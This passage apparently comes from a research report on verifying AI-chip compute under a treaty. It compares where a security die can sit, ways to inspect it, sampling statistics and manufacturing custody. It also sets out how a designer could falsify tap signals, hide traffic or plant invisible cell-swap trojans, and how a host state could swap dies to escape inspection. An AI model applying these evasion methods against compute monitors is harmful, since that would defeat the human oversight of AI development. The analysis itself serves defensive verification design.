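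The two groups largely agree about what a stacked monitor can do, but differ over whom it has to resist. Under a treaty, that depends on who designed the compute die. If the host state bought its chips from companies in the verifying state, the verifying state has little reason to suspect that the taps favour the host, but if the host state's own companies designed the chips, the objection applies in full. An agreement between two states that both make AI chips would have to address the second case.

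This objection applies to any security die that relies on a tap, including one on an interposer that receives its information over a side link. The compute die doesn't use the copy of the signal that a tap sends to the security die, so the designer can falsify that copy without affecting the computation. The designer can't falsify memory requests in the same way, because the compute die would then receive the wrong data. The designer can still encrypt or disguise the memory traffic, but the compute die can't work without it.

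### Catching false signals

Comparing the tap readings with power draw or memory traffic would expose a chip that was reported as idle while running at full power. It would be much less effective at catching a counter that missed one operation in ten, because the relation between power and useful computation varies too much across workloads. The parties could allow for such undercounting by setting the cap well below the level that worries them.

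Shayan and colleagues suggest another approach, which is to run the same function on equivalent dies from two suppliers and check whether the results agree. Two unconnected suppliers are unlikely to insert the same hidden circuit. They consider this safe only if the suppliers also use different factories and license circuit designs from different sources. That condition is hard to meet for AI chips, because most come from TSMC's factories. A rigged tap would also leave the computation's results unchanged, so the parties would have to compare the tap readings for the same job, but chips with different designs might count operations differently.

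If only one supplier is available, Shayan and colleagues would give two copies of the same die the same inputs in different orders. A hidden circuit that waits for a particular sequence may then activate in one copy but not the other. Restarting the copies regularly would defeat a simple timer. The method can still miss a circuit that responds to a single input. The researchers tried their ideas on standard test circuits, a small processor, a signal-processing circuit and an encryption circuit, all far simpler than an AI chip.

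A third possibility is to have the security die search for hidden circuits while the processor runs. Huffmire and colleagues hoped this would work once researchers had learned to recognise such circuits, and *3D Execution Monitor (3D-EM)* (Bilzor, 2011) proposed a stacked monitor for the purpose. But a monitor that gets its evidence through taps has the same problem as before, because it would be less useful against the designer who placed the taps than against a factory saboteur who did not know where they were.

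### What the security die needs from its neighbour

Huffmire and colleagues' rule that a security die should not depend on an untrusted processor applies to timing and communication as well as to power.

A die on the interposer has its own joints for power, so it avoids the risk that the compute die will switch it off, as does a bonded die underneath the compute die. It still depends on the host state's electricity supply.

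The two dies' timing is also harder to separate in a bonded stack. Taps carry signals directly from one die's circuits to the other's, so the security die must read each signal while it is valid. Dies from different factories may also have different electrical properties. If the security die took its clock from the compute die, a slower clock would distort its measurements of how long work took. If it had to wait for a reply, the compute die could stall it by never replying. Huffmire and colleagues recommend timing circuits that the processor cannot interfere with and communication rules that tolerate misbehaviour. These precautions also make sense on an interposer, where they are easier to adopt because a link between separate chips can let each keep its own clock.

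If a bonded die communicates through the compute die, it must encrypt its messages to keep them private, as well as sign them. The compute die could also delay an inspector's instructions or a software update, so messages in both directions would need serial numbers or deadlines. Huffmire and colleagues suggest that the two dies could take turns using the same external pins. The security die would enforce the schedule by overriding the compute die's controller, but the override would rely on circuits supplied by the compute die's designer.

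A hostile compute die could also use any connection between the dies to interfere with the security die. Huffmire and colleagues say that designers must leave no connection through which the processor could send excess voltage or overwhelm the security die with requests. A bonded die with thousands of taps has far more connections to protect than a die with a side link on an interposer.

### Position against distance

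These attacks can help test whether the security die's closeness to the compute die matters more than its position in a path the compute die has to use. If a security die that only monitors traffic over an interposer side link were instead bonded on top of the compute die, its connection would be much harder for the host state's laboratory to reach, but the change would not protect against a designer who had rigged the taps.

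If the security die stays on the interposer but serves as a gateway, a laboratory could still attack its wires, but cutting them would also disable the compute die's links. The laboratory would have to build a working replacement for the gateway to keep the chip useful. The compute die's designer could no longer hide traffic by rigging a tap, and would have to disguise the traffic or get an undeclared wire past the inspection of the interposer. The gateway therefore helps against both adversaries, whereas bonding alone helps against only one. This supports the view that the security die's position in the data path matters more than its distance from the compute die when the compute die's designer is untrustworthy.

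Placing the security die close to the compute die is more valuable when the security die is in a required path. A security die underneath the compute die is in such a path, and its joint is very hard to reopen, so it should be the hardest to replace with a dummy.

The ranking could reverse if the verifying state trusts the compute die's designer. It could then rely on the taps, and the main danger would be an attack by a laboratory in the host state. A bonded die that only monitors could then be better than a gateway, particularly for a rule that depends on counting operations inside the compute die.

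## Inspecting the security die in a finished package

A security die beside the compute die is easier to inspect than one bonded to it, and a die bonded underneath the compute die is the hardest to inspect. No current method can check every circuit in an intact package against its published design, so whatever the placement, the parties would have to cut open a random sample of packages and use quicker, less invasive checks on the rest.

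Inspection is easier for the host state because it already has the packages. It could open some of them to look for hidden circuits in the security die, if the verifying state agreed not to treat the broken seals as tampering. The verifying state has to negotiate access, choose the packages itself and persuade the host state that the inspection will not reveal the compute die's design.

### Which surfaces inspectors can reach

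Inspectors can examine a die's transistors from the wired face or through the bare silicon on the back. The table shows what obstructs each route once the package is complete.

| Location of the security circuits | What lies above | What lies below | Easiest way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die beside the compute die | The cooler | Microbumps and the interposer | Take off the cooler and any lid |
| Die on top of the compute die | The cooler | The bond and the compute die | Take off the cooler and any lid |
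| Die underneath the compute die | The bond and the compute die | The interposer and the substrate | Grind away the substrate and interposer |
| Active interposer | All the dies | The substrate | Grind away the substrate |

A package can return to service after this kind of inspection because technicians can put the cooler back. They would still have to break and replace the enclosure's seal. If the enclosure is tamper-responsive, they would also need an authorised way to open it without erasing the keys.

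Grinding destroys the package, so an active interposer is hard to inspect after assembly, which is a drawback of putting monitors there. Inspectors can reach the back of a gateway die on a passive interposer, but they would also have to check the interposer for undeclared wires, which lie under the dies.

### Looking through silicon with infrared light

Silicon blocks visible light but is transparent at wavelengths above about 1,100 nanometres. An infrared camera pointed at the back of a die can therefore photograph the transistors on the far side. Huang (2023) developed a cheap version of this method, called IRIS, which uses a lightly modified digital camera and a light source at about 1,050 nanometres. At that wavelength, some light gets through the die and the camera's silicon sensor can still detect it. The method does no damage and shows details about a micrometre across.

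The infrared images are too coarse to identify individual logic gates, but they show larger blocks of circuitry. Huang suggests combining them with self-tests. A self-test can confirm that the expected circuits work, but a hidden circuit might detect the test and return the right answers. Such a circuit needs room on the die, and the images put an upper limit on how much unexplained circuitry the die could contain.

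On his website, Bunnie Studios, Huang applies this to the Baochip-1x, a chip with a published logic design. Even the smallest block of memory is much larger than the finest detail visible in an infrared image, so a user can count the blocks and rule out a hidden one. Inspectors could do the same with a security die, since it would also have an open design.

A silicon or gallium arsenide lens pressed against the die gives a sharper picture. In the magazine Electronic Device Failure Analysis (2026), Kristof Jacobs of the Belgian research institute imec cites resolutions of 170 to 210 nanometres for such lenses.

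Metal blocks infrared light, so an infrared image shows nothing beyond the first dense layer of wiring. If the security die is on top of the compute die, this helps protect the host state's secrets, because the security die's wiring hides the circuits below. If the security die is underneath, a camera above the package would photograph the compute die's secret circuits but not the security die.

### Using sound to find gaps

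An acoustic microscope sends ultrasound into a package and records the echoes. The package sits in a liquid while the microscope scans a focused beam across it (Meshki Zadeh, Brand and Dehghan-Niri, 2025, *Recent Progress in Structural Integrity Evaluation of Microelectronic Packaging*). Sound reflects strongly from air, so even a thin gap between two layers stands out. The method leaves the package intact and has micrometre-scale resolution.

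Higher frequencies give sharper images but don't penetrate as deeply. A typical 300-megahertz lens has a focal length of 2.5 millimetres, compared with about 80 micrometres for a 1-gigahertz lens. Technicians may therefore have to thin a die before using the 1-gigahertz lens to inspect a joint beneath it.

Woychik, Abdilla and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding*, describe acoustic microscopy as the main tool for finding gaps in bonded interfaces, but say that noise and weak contrast limit it when the connections are very close together. Very short laser pulses can do better than ordinary ultrasound. The pulse heats the surface, which expands and sends a sound wave downwards, and a laser then detects the echo. Onto Innovation, which sells inspection equipment, reports images of gaps as small as 1 micrometre in *Buried Void Inspection in High Bandwidth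 Memory with Picosecond Laser Acoustics* (2026).

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal and Acoustic Measurements of Hybrid Bonding Stacks*, used similar pulses on a hybrid-bonded stack of six dies. They detected a separate echo from the surface where two sets of copper pads meet, and its shape may indicate how well the pads have bonded. But they first had to polish the stack at a shallow angle until less than a micrometre of material covered the layers they wanted to measure, so they did not test an intact package.

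Under a treaty, acoustic inspection could help show whether someone had separated the dies and tried to rejoin them, because a repaired bond would probably contain gaps. It could not show what the circuits on either side of the bond do.

### Using X-rays to map the connections

X-rays pass through silicon more easily than through copper and solder, so they can show the connections inside a package. In computed tomography, a computer combines X-ray images taken from many angles as the package rotates into a three-dimensional picture. The rays spread out from a tiny source, so moving the package closer to the source magnifies it more. A large, flat package cannot get very close because its edges would hit the source as it rotated.

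In *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology*, Yahyaei, Khan and colleagues (2026) simulated a production-line scanner with 15 centimetres between the X-ray source and the package, which gave a resolution of only about 7 micrometres. They also examined a scan of the Tesla P100, an Nvidia AI chip on a silicon interposer, at a resolution of 0.7 micrometres. Even this sharper scan did not clearly show the interposer's wiring just below the microbumps. They recommend that features be two to three times as large as the scanner's resolution.

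Laminography is a variant of computed tomography for flat objects. The X-rays pass through the package at an angle while it turns, which lets the source get closer. Gelb (2026), in *Role Of X-Ray Technologies In Device Reliability*, says that machines using the two methods now routinely scan intact devices at 300 nanometres within minutes. Gelb works for Sigray, which makes such machines. But Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), most of them at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, say in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* that chip makers still have no great option for rapid, non-destructive imaging below 500 nanometres.

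A scan with a resolution of 300 nanometres should reveal undeclared wires in some interposers, such as those Woychik's company makes with wires 1 to 2 micrometres wide. Finding finer wires would require a sharper scan or a destructive check.

X-rays can also show hybrid bonds, at least the larger ones. *X-ray Imaging Breakthroughs for Hybrid Bonding Inspection* (Hållstedt, 2026) presents scans of AMD's Ryzen 7 5800X3D that clearly show individual bond pads. This desktop processor has hybrid bonds 9 micrometres apart and vertical connections 1.5 micrometres wide. Hållstedt works for Excillum, which makes X-ray sources.

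Inspectors could use a scan like this to count a bonded security die's connections and find any that are missing or out of place. A pitch of 9 micrometres allows more connections than most monitoring requires, so the parties could choose it over a finer pitch to keep the bond easy to inspect.

### Finding a gap is easier than confirming a circuit

Most research on inspecting bonds aims to find manufacturing faults, and even this is difficult. Semiconductor Engineering's *Metrology Under Pressure* reports that infrared, acoustic and X-ray methods usually miss the smallest gaps in closely spaced hybrid bonds. Manufacturers also measure the electrical resistance of thousands of connections in special test structures, because a poor joint has higher resistance.

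A treaty inspector has a harder job than someone checking for manufacturing faults, because a die without faults can still contain a hidden circuit or a connection to the wrong circuit. To confirm that a die matches its design, the inspector has to identify its transistors and follow wires that may be 100 nanometres wide or less.

Fonseca and colleagues show how slow this is with X-rays. They scanned a chip made with a 130-nanometre process, which is more than 20 years old, and could make out wires 160 nanometres wide at a resolution of 75 to 80 nanometres. The scan covered about 1,200 cubic micrometres and took just over 10 hours. If the wiring were equally thick throughout, one such machine would need more than 150 years to scan the 50-square-millimetre security die imagined earlier. The researchers think they could have got a similar picture in under two hours, but at that speed the whole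 die would still take about 30 years. They also had to thin the chip to around 12 micrometres, so the method destroys the package.

A synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays, can show much finer detail. In ptychography, researchers shine the beam on many overlapping spots and calculate an image from how each spot scatters it. Fonseca and colleagues cite a resolution of 4 nanometres.

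Nanoscale X-ray imaging is still slow. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* (2022) describes a 12.5-hour scan of a 25-by-93-micrometre piece of a 16-nanometre chip. The first stage of computing took another 362 hours on eight Nvidia processors. At that speed, scanning a 50-square-millimetre die would take about 30 years of beam time. The paper proposes a neural network to reduce both the scanning and the computing.

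Researchers can combine ptychography with laminography, which suits flat samples better but leaves out some viewing angles. In *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023), even an image built from 2,000 scans was still ambiguous in the depth direction, so an inspector might find it hard to tell which layer a wire belongs to.

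X-rays are more practical for examining a small suspicious area. *Correlative X-ray Nanotomography and FIB-SEM Microscopy for Hybrid Bond Failure Analysis* (2025) describes a scan with 50-nanometre resolution that locates a fault in a prepared sample. Technicians then cut into that spot with an ion beam and examine it under an electron microscope.

### Taking the die apart

To check a whole die in detail, technicians usually grind or etch it away and photograph the exposed layers with a scanning electron microscope. Software then compares the photographs with the design files.

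A team from Bochum in Germany and its collaborators tested this on chips made with 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes. Some members altered small parts of the design files after the chips were made, so that the mismatches between files and chips would stand in for tampering at a factory. Others photographed the chips' transistor layer from the back and compared the images with the altered files. They missed changes only on the 28-nanometre chip. In Ruhr University Bochum's *detecting manipulations in microchips*, team member Steffen Becker suggests that better microscopes, a clean room and machine learning could improve the results.

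Better images may not be enough, however. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same photographs with an improved method that found every change in the original test. The researchers then looked for changes an attacker could have made without being noticed. Chip designers build circuits from a library of small ready-made blocks called standard cells. In all four libraries, the researchers found cells with different functions that looked the same or almost the same from the back. Most were logical opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on and one that inverts it.

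Dorschel and colleagues designed a backdoor for a small open-source processor by swapping such cells. The backdoor would give a program privileges it should not have, and the photographs would not reveal the swap. A more sensitive kind of electron microscopy might distinguish some of these cells by the impurities in their silicon, but using it across a whole die would be expensive.

The researchers recommend identifying the lookalike cells in advance and telling the design software not to use them. They expect this to have little effect on area or speed. The parties could easily adopt this rule for a security die, since they control its design. They could also choose an older manufacturing process, since the smallest of the four processes had the most lookalikes, but the die would then use more power.

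Petrie and Aarne suggest that inspection would also be easier if some or all of the security logic ran on an FPGA, because its repeating structure makes physical irregularities easier to spot. The parties could also load different but equivalent versions of the logic, so that someone who planted a hidden circuit in the factory could not know where to attack.

The security die's placement affects how much work technicians must do before photographing it. If it is beside or on top of the compute die, they can start working on its back once the cooler is off. If it is underneath the compute die, they first have to remove the substrate, the interposer and the solder between them without damaging the thin die above.

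### Why a random sample can be enough

Inspectors cannot destructively inspect every package, but a random sample is enough if the forbidden activity requires many altered packages. Suppose the host state has altered a fraction *f* of its packages, for instance by replacing their security dies with dummies. If inspectors choose *n* packages at random, the chance that they pick at least one altered package is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

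If the host state has altered 1 percent of its packages and the inspectors choose 300 at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered package is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95 percent. The total number of packages makes little difference as long as it is much larger than the sample.

| Share of packages altered | 30 inspected | 300 inspected | 3,000 inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
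| 1 percent | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1 percent | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01 percent | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

A state that wanted to hide a training run on 10,000 of its million AI chips would be in the top row. Like sampling data, sampling packages would almost certainly fail to catch a state that needed only one altered chip to steal a model, because a sample of 300 would have a 0.03 percent chance of including that chip.

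These figures assume that the laboratory recognises every alteration it examines. If it recognises only half of them, the 95 percent falls to about 78 percent. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) warns that taking a few chips apart cannot show that a whole batch is free of hidden circuits added at the factory. If the change is in the design, however, every copy contains it, and even one sample can be enough if the laboratory notices the change.

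Inspectors could therefore examine a few security dies in full detail to look for changes common to all of them. For the rest of the sample, they could use faster checks that would reveal a missing connection or a substituted die.

The selection has to be random and hard to predict. If the host state knew which packages the inspectors would choose, it could leave those unaltered or swap in clean ones before the inspectors arrived. Inspectors could announce their choices on site and have each selected security die sign a fresh message to prove its identity before anyone removed it.

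Inspectors could cheaply add broken chips to the sample. Petrie and Aarne note that when Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, hardware problems caused 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions. A large data centre will therefore have some failed packages that inspectors can destroy without wasting working chips. But these packages could not replace the random sample, because the host state might be able to choose which ones failed.

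Between inspections, the parties could rely on tamper-evident seals and cameras like those inspectors use to monitor nuclear material. Petrie and Aarne report that people have apparently defeated some Cold War seals, but they think it would be hard to do this undetected on a large fraction of a data centre's chips.

### What each sample costs, and what it reveals

Destroying 300 packages would cost $9 million at $30,000 each, the price Baker and colleagues use for an H100. That is 0.03 percent of the value of a million such chips, so the hardware should be affordable. The laboratory work could cost more, especially if the security die is bonded underneath the compute die.

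If the security die is on the interposer, the parties might be able to take it apart for inspection without losing the compute die. It has its own solder joints, so technicians could in principle melt them, remove the die and solder in a new one. Manufacturers usually fill the space around the joints with a hard resin, which makes this difficult, and no one appears to have published an attempt on an AI package for this purpose. If the security die is bonded to the compute die, taking it apart means losing the compute die as well.

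Separate joints also make it easier to protect the host state's secrets. The inspectors could take only the security die, whose design both sides already know, and the host state would keep everything else.

If the security die is bonded on top of the compute die, technicians would reach its transistors and wiring first. They could stop at the bond and return the rest of the package to the host state. They would have little room for error, since the wiring on the chip that Fonseca and colleagues scanned was only 3.3 micrometres thick. The host state might insist that its own technicians do the grinding while the inspectors watch. If the security die is underneath the compute die, the same approach could work from below after technicians remove the substrate and interposer.

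An inspection that stops at the bond does not check the taps, however. A security die's pads may all be in the right place, but the wires that feed them run through the compute die. To confirm that a tap carries the right signal, someone has to trace its wire back to the source, through circuits that the compute die's designer wants to keep secret. The same is true of taps that reach a security die on an interposer through microbumps.

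If the designer agreed to reveal only the small areas around the taps, inspectors could see where a tap's path starts but would still have to trust the circuits that supply its signal. More detailed inspection would reveal more of the design, eventually including much of the information that the security die was supposed to make unnecessary. A gateway die avoids most of this problem because inspectors can check it using images of the gateway and the interposer, without seeing inside the compute die.

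The problem is also smaller if the compute dies come from a company in the verifying state, because the host state would have no design secrets of its own to protect. The company might still object to inspections in a laboratory where the host state's experts were present.

Limited resolution can protect secrets during routine checks. An X-ray scan at 300 nanometres shows solder joints, bond pads and perhaps the interposer's wires, but it cannot show the logic inside a modern AI chip. A host state could therefore allow many more of these scans than detailed ones.

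### Inspecting the die before bonding

Supporters of bonding can reply that the best time to inspect the security die is before it is attached. Inspectors can then reach both sides of it, and they can't learn the compute die's secrets because no compute die is present. Each destroyed sample costs only as much as a small, simple chip, so the parties could take hundreds of them apart.

Woychik and colleagues explain that manufacturers who bond individual dies to a wafer test them first and use only those that work. Inspectors could choose their sample at the same stage. Semiconductor Engineering also reports that checking the surfaces just before bonding can catch contamination that no later inspection would find.

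The parties would then keep the approved dies under joint custody, with locks, seals and observers from both sides, until they had watched the bonding. This would remove much of the interposer's advantage in inspecting the security die itself. The custody would have to be continuous, because a die swapped in after the inspection would be much harder to examine once it was in a stack.

Inspection before bonding cannot show whether the taps have joined properly or whether they connect to the right circuits in the compute die. X-rays and electrical tests of the finished package could show whether the taps have joined properly, but checking that they connect to the right circuits would remain as difficult as before.

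It also cannot reveal tampering that happens later, perhaps after years in the host state's data centres. Inspectors would still have to sample packages in use, but they would mainly look for a substituted die, a cut connection or a reopened joint. X-ray and acoustic imaging might find many such changes without destroying the package, and infrared imaging could help wherever the back of the security die was accessible. Inspectors could then reserve the electron microscope for suspicious packages and a small random share of the others.

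## Making, testing and replacing the security die separately

Inspecting security dies before they are attached helps only if the parties can make and guard them separately from the compute die. Both placements allow this until the security die is attached. However, bonding it to the compute die requires much more from the compute die's designer beforehand. The bonding would also probably take place in one of the world's most advanced chip plants, where rival states would find it hardest to arrange joint supervision.

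### What the designers have to agree on

A security die on a side link needs space on the interposer, a power supply and a link that the compute die supports. If the link followed an open standard such as UCIe, the compute die's designer could add a standard port without learning the security die's layout or revealing the compute die's. Later versions of both dies could keep the same port. With a gateway die, the two dies' designers have to agree on more, because the gateway die has to handle all the memory or network connections that pass through it.

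Putting monitors in an active interposer requires no change to the compute die, but the interposer has to fit that die. In the design process that Williams and colleagues describe, software projects each chiplet's microbump pattern onto the interposer, where the bumps become input and output pins. The chiplet's designer has to disclose the position and purpose of each bump, but not the circuits connected to it.

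Bonding requires the pads on the two dies to line up within a fraction of a micrometre, so the compute die's designer must disclose where each tap reaches the surface. Each tap has to start at a circuit that matters to the treaty, so a full list of taps would show a rival roughly where the die's main parts are. The designer also has to prepare the whole face for bonding. In *YAP+*, a model of hybrid-bonding failures, Chen and Gupta (2025) explain that manufacturers add dummy pads, which carry no signals, because polishing leaves a flat surface only if the copper is evenly spread.

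A new compute die would usually have a new layout, so the bonded security die would need new pad positions. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding security hardware to all the leading AI chip designs would take one to four years. A standard port would face the same delay the first time, but later chips could reuse the port. The parties could reduce the repeated work for a bonded die by keeping its circuits fixed and redesigning only its top wiring layers. Inspectors would then need to recheck only those layers.

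### Is a bonded security die really optional?

Valamehr and colleagues say that including a security die "does not affect the function, performance, or cost of the computation plane". They are comparing two processors that both have connection points, one with a security die and one without.

The comparison leaves out the cost of adding the connection points. Valamehr and colleagues say in the same article that designers must modify the processor to support active monitoring. The extra area would be small, but buyers who never use a security die would also pay for it.

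The claim also does not account for how AI chips are packaged today. If the security die goes underneath, the compute die needs bonding pads where an ordinary chip has microbumps. The manufacturer adds either the pads or the microbumps at the end, so both versions could share all the earlier steps. If the security die goes on top, an ordinary compute die would need added TSVs, and a company that wanted a single design would have to put them in every chip. The security die is therefore close to optional only when it goes underneath.

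Baker and colleagues warn that strengthening security features inside an AI chip may require delaying or replacing the whole chip, or changing its supply chain. A separate security die is meant to avoid this, but bonding it to the compute die reintroduces some of the problem. For example, a mistake in the position of the taps could delay the compute die.

### Dividing production between factories

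Split manufacturing divides the making of a chip or package between factories the buyer trusts and factories it does not. Valamehr and colleagues propose that an unsecured factory make the processor, a trusted factory make the security die and a trusted facility join them. They contrast this with a plan from IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, in which an untrusted factory makes the transistors and a trusted one adds the wiring. That plan requires one factory to finish another's wafers, which Valamehr and colleagues called an open research challenge in 2012, when joining finished dies was already proven.

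Either placement lets the security die come from an older factory. Vashistha and colleagues give the example of an interposer holding a 14-nanometre memory die and a 22-nanometre processor from different factories. Williams and colleagues think a fully trusted domestic factory could realistically make active interposers with 65- or 90-nanometre processes.

Two rival states have no domestic factory in common, so they would have to supervise one together. Aarne and Petrie outline a plan in which overseers watch the production line, chips go to randomly chosen testing facilities, and a random sample undergoes full imaging. A saboteur would have to alter several machines unnoticed, rig the random assignment so that the altered chips went to a corrupt testing facility, and escape the final sampling. Aarne and Petrie would also publish the procedures and reward teams, including intelligence agencies,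 that compromised production. They expect even an imperfect version of the plan to make production a less attractive target than other parts of the system.

Random assignment is especially important under a treaty because split manufacturing loses one of its usual benefits. Williams and colleagues point out that a factory that never sees the interposer's wiring can't tell where a hidden circuit would do the most damage. But once both sides have examined the security die, little about it can still be kept secret from its factory.

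### How hybrid bonding works

The manufacturer coats each wafer with an insulator such as silicon dioxide, etches small pits in the insulator, lines them with a thin metal barrier and fills them with copper to form pads. Polishing removes the excess copper and leaves the pads slightly lower than the insulator. *Assessment of the Risk of Crack Formation at a Hybrid Bonding Interface* describes how a plasma then makes the insulator's surface reactive, so that two such surfaces stick together when they touch.

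A machine aligns the dies and brings them into contact at room temperature, with only the insulators touching. The manufacturer then heats the pair, and the copper pads expand more than the insulator until facing pads meet, press together and fuse. According to *Low-Temperature Cu/SiO2 Hybrid Bonding with Low Contact Resistance Using (111)-Oriented Cu Surfaces*, copper expands nearly four times as much as silicon dioxide. A pad 1 micrometre deep that warms by 300 degrees Celsius grows roughly 4 nanometres more than the insulator around it.

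The heat also turns the weak attraction between the insulators into a permanent chemical bond. Adeia's *Reworkable Die-to-Wafer Hybrid Bonding Processes Enable Higher-Yield Semiconductor Integration* says that nobody can then separate the dies without damaging them, and that manufacturers typically discard the whole assembly if they find a defect.

Dust is a serious problem because silicon is too stiff to bend around it. Chen and Gupta report that a particle 1 micrometre thick can open a gap hundreds of micrometres wide. At a 9-micrometre pitch, a gap 400 micrometres across would break about 1,500 connections. Spare connections help only if they are far enough from the originals to escape the same gap. In Chen and Gupta's model, dies also survive particles better when their essential pads are close together. Grouping pads this way conflicts with placing taps all over the compute die, so a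 designer might have to bring important signals to the surface in two distant places.

In *The Quest for 3D Hybrid Bonding*, Vardaman (2025), of the consultancy TechSearch International, compares the tolerances of microbumps and hybrid bonds using figures from the equipment maker KLA. Microbumps must be aligned to within about 3 to 10 micrometres, and hybrid bonds to within 0.3. A die may warp by 60 to 100 micrometres if it has microbumps, but only 10 to 20 if it has hybrid bonds. Vardaman says that hybrid bonding needs at least a class 100 cleanroom. According to Chip Scale Review (2023), the bonding machine must meet a stricter standard, ISO 3, which allows about a hundredth as many particles and is also the standard in chip factories.

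Manufacturers already meet these requirements for AI chips. AMD's MI300 has processor and accelerator dies bonded to larger dies that sit on an interposer, much like a compute die with a security die underneath. But AMD designed all of those dies itself. Vardaman lists combining dies from different manufacturing technologies as a remaining difficulty. Vardaman also says that manufacturers need to check the alignment of every die, but current methods are too slow. A security die from an older factory would face both problems.

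### Where the parties would need joint custody

The security dies need joint custody from manufacture until they are securely attached. If they are bonded, the last part of that period may take place in the compute die maker's plant. Semiconductor Engineering's *Catching Critical Defects In TSVs And Stacked Chips* says that hybrid bonding belongs entirely to neither the chip factory nor the packaging company. However, the need for cleanliness favours a site with chip-factory conditions. Manufacturers often bond dies to an uncut wafer, and if that wafer holds the compute dies, the security dies have to travel to it. Overseers from both states would then need access to a plant whose owner closely guards its methods.

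TSMC also assembles interposer packages for AI chips. But microbumps have looser tolerances, so a separate, jointly supervised plant could more easily attach the security die.

The manufacturer can still replace the security die for a short time after hybrid bonding, because the bond is fairly weak until it is heated. Adeia, which develops bonding technology, reports removing dies with a thin blade or by gluing a metal stud to the back and pulling. Technicians have up to seven days to do this if the bonded dies are kept at room temperature, and a month or more at −20 degrees Celsius. About 95 to 100 percent of the replacement bonds worked in electrical tests, similar to the rate for first attempts.

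A manufacturer could use this time to look for gaps and replace a badly bonded security die. It could not yet test the taps electrically, because the copper pads don't join until the heating step. Somebody could also swap an approved security die for a dummy during this time, so the overseers must watch the pair until it has been heated.

A microbump joint is easiest to redo before the manufacturer fills the gap around it with resin. *Assembly challenges and approaches for 2.5D chiplet based system* (2023) describes this filling step. The resin also makes it harder to substitute another die, so overseers should stay at least until the resin sets.

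### Testing before the dies are joined

Manufacturers test each wafer with fine probes before assembly and map which dies work, as EV Group's *Hybrid and Fusion Bonding* describes. The industry calls dies that pass "known good dies". Bonding two whole wafers gives better alignment but pairs good dies with bad ones, and requires the two dies to be about the same size. A small security die would therefore suit die-to-wafer bonding.

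Slides from MEPTEC, a trade group for chip packaging and testing, say that "known not bad" would be a more accurate term than "known good", because a test can miss faults. Suppose 95 percent of security dies work and testing catches 98 percent of the faulty ones. Of every 1,000 dies, 50 are faulty and one of those passes. If only 60 percent of the much larger compute dies work and testing catches the same share of faulty ones, eight faulty dies pass for every 1,000 tested. A simple security die should therefore cause few of the package's failures.

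According to the MEPTEC slides, probing also damages dies. A scratch matters more on a bonded security die, whose surface must be almost perfectly flat, so the die should have separate test pads or run most of its tests itself.

Only the compute die's designer can fully test it, so the verifying state would have to accept the designer's word that a die had failed. A dishonest designer could report working dies as failures and divert them to an unmonitored data centre. Supervision would therefore have to include counting the compute dies and destroying the rejects with either placement.

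### What a failed joint costs

A package works only if all its parts and joints work. If the failures are independent, its yield, the share of packages that work, is

*Y*<sub>package</sub> = *Y*<sub>compute</sub> × *Y*<sub>security</sub> × *Y*<sub>other parts</sub> × *Y*<sub>joints</sub>

For example, if the compute die, the security die and the other parts each have a 99 percent chance of working after testing, and the joints have a 98 percent chance, about 95 percent of packages work. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) separates the joints between the dies and the interposer from those between the interposer and the package substrate.

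The cost model *CATCH* (2025) gives a formula for the joints between stacked dies. For one die with *N* connections, it is

*Y*<sub>joint</sub> = *Y*<sub>connection</sub><sup>*N*</sup> × *Y*<sub>alignment</sub> × 1/(1 + *DA*)

Here *D* is the number of harmful particles per square centimetre and *A* is the bonded area. The last factor applies only to hybrid bonding. A joint is also more likely to fail if it has more connections. If a joint has 10,000 connections, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing, about 1 percent of joints fail.

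The table uses made-up prices of $1,000 for a compute die, $500 for an interposer and $5,000 for all the parts of a package. The bonded rows include only failures caused by particles and exclude the price of the security die. The particle densities are 0.1 and 0.01 per square centimetre, both of which Chen and Gupta use in their model. The 0.5 percent failure rate for microbumps is an assumption.

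| Security die | Joints that fail | Value lost each time | Average loss per good package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonded, 50 mm², 0.1 particles per cm² | 4.8% | $1,000 | $50 |
| Bonded, 50 mm², 0.01 particles per cm² | 0.5% | $1,000 | $5 |
| Bonded, 800 mm², 0.1 particles per cm² | 44% | $1,000 | $800 |
| Bonded, 800 mm², 0.01 particles per cm² | 7.4% | $1,000 | $80 |
| On the interposer, tested after all the dies are attached | 0.5% | $5,000 | $25 |
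| On the interposer, attached and tested first | 0.5% | $500 | $2.50 |

A bad bond between the security die and the compute die ruins the compute die but leaves the memory and interposer unharmed, because the manufacturer has not attached them yet. A bad microbump joint between the security die and the interposer can ruin the whole package if nobody finds it until assembly is finished and repair fails. The interposer's advantage therefore depends partly on the order of assembly.

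A small bonded die is affordable in all these cases, since even a $50 loss is less than 0.2 percent of a $30,000 chip's price. With the dirtier process, a full-size security die would add about 2.7 percent, more than the 1 to 2 percent that Petrie and Aarne think developers would typically accept. The formula probably overstates this loss, because it treats every particle as fatal even though many would land among dummy pads or duplicated power connections. But a manufacturer short of compute dies would value each one at much more than its production cost.

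A package with a failed security die may still contain a working compute die. The parties would have to repair or destroy the package under supervision, since the compute die could otherwise be used as an unmonitored AI chip.

### Correcting a flaw after deployment

The parties could correct many flaws with a software update. Petrie and Aarne would have the security processor accept an update only if enough of the parties named in advance approved it. This approach works equally well in either placement. If some of the logic ran on an FPGA, an update could also change that part of the hardware.

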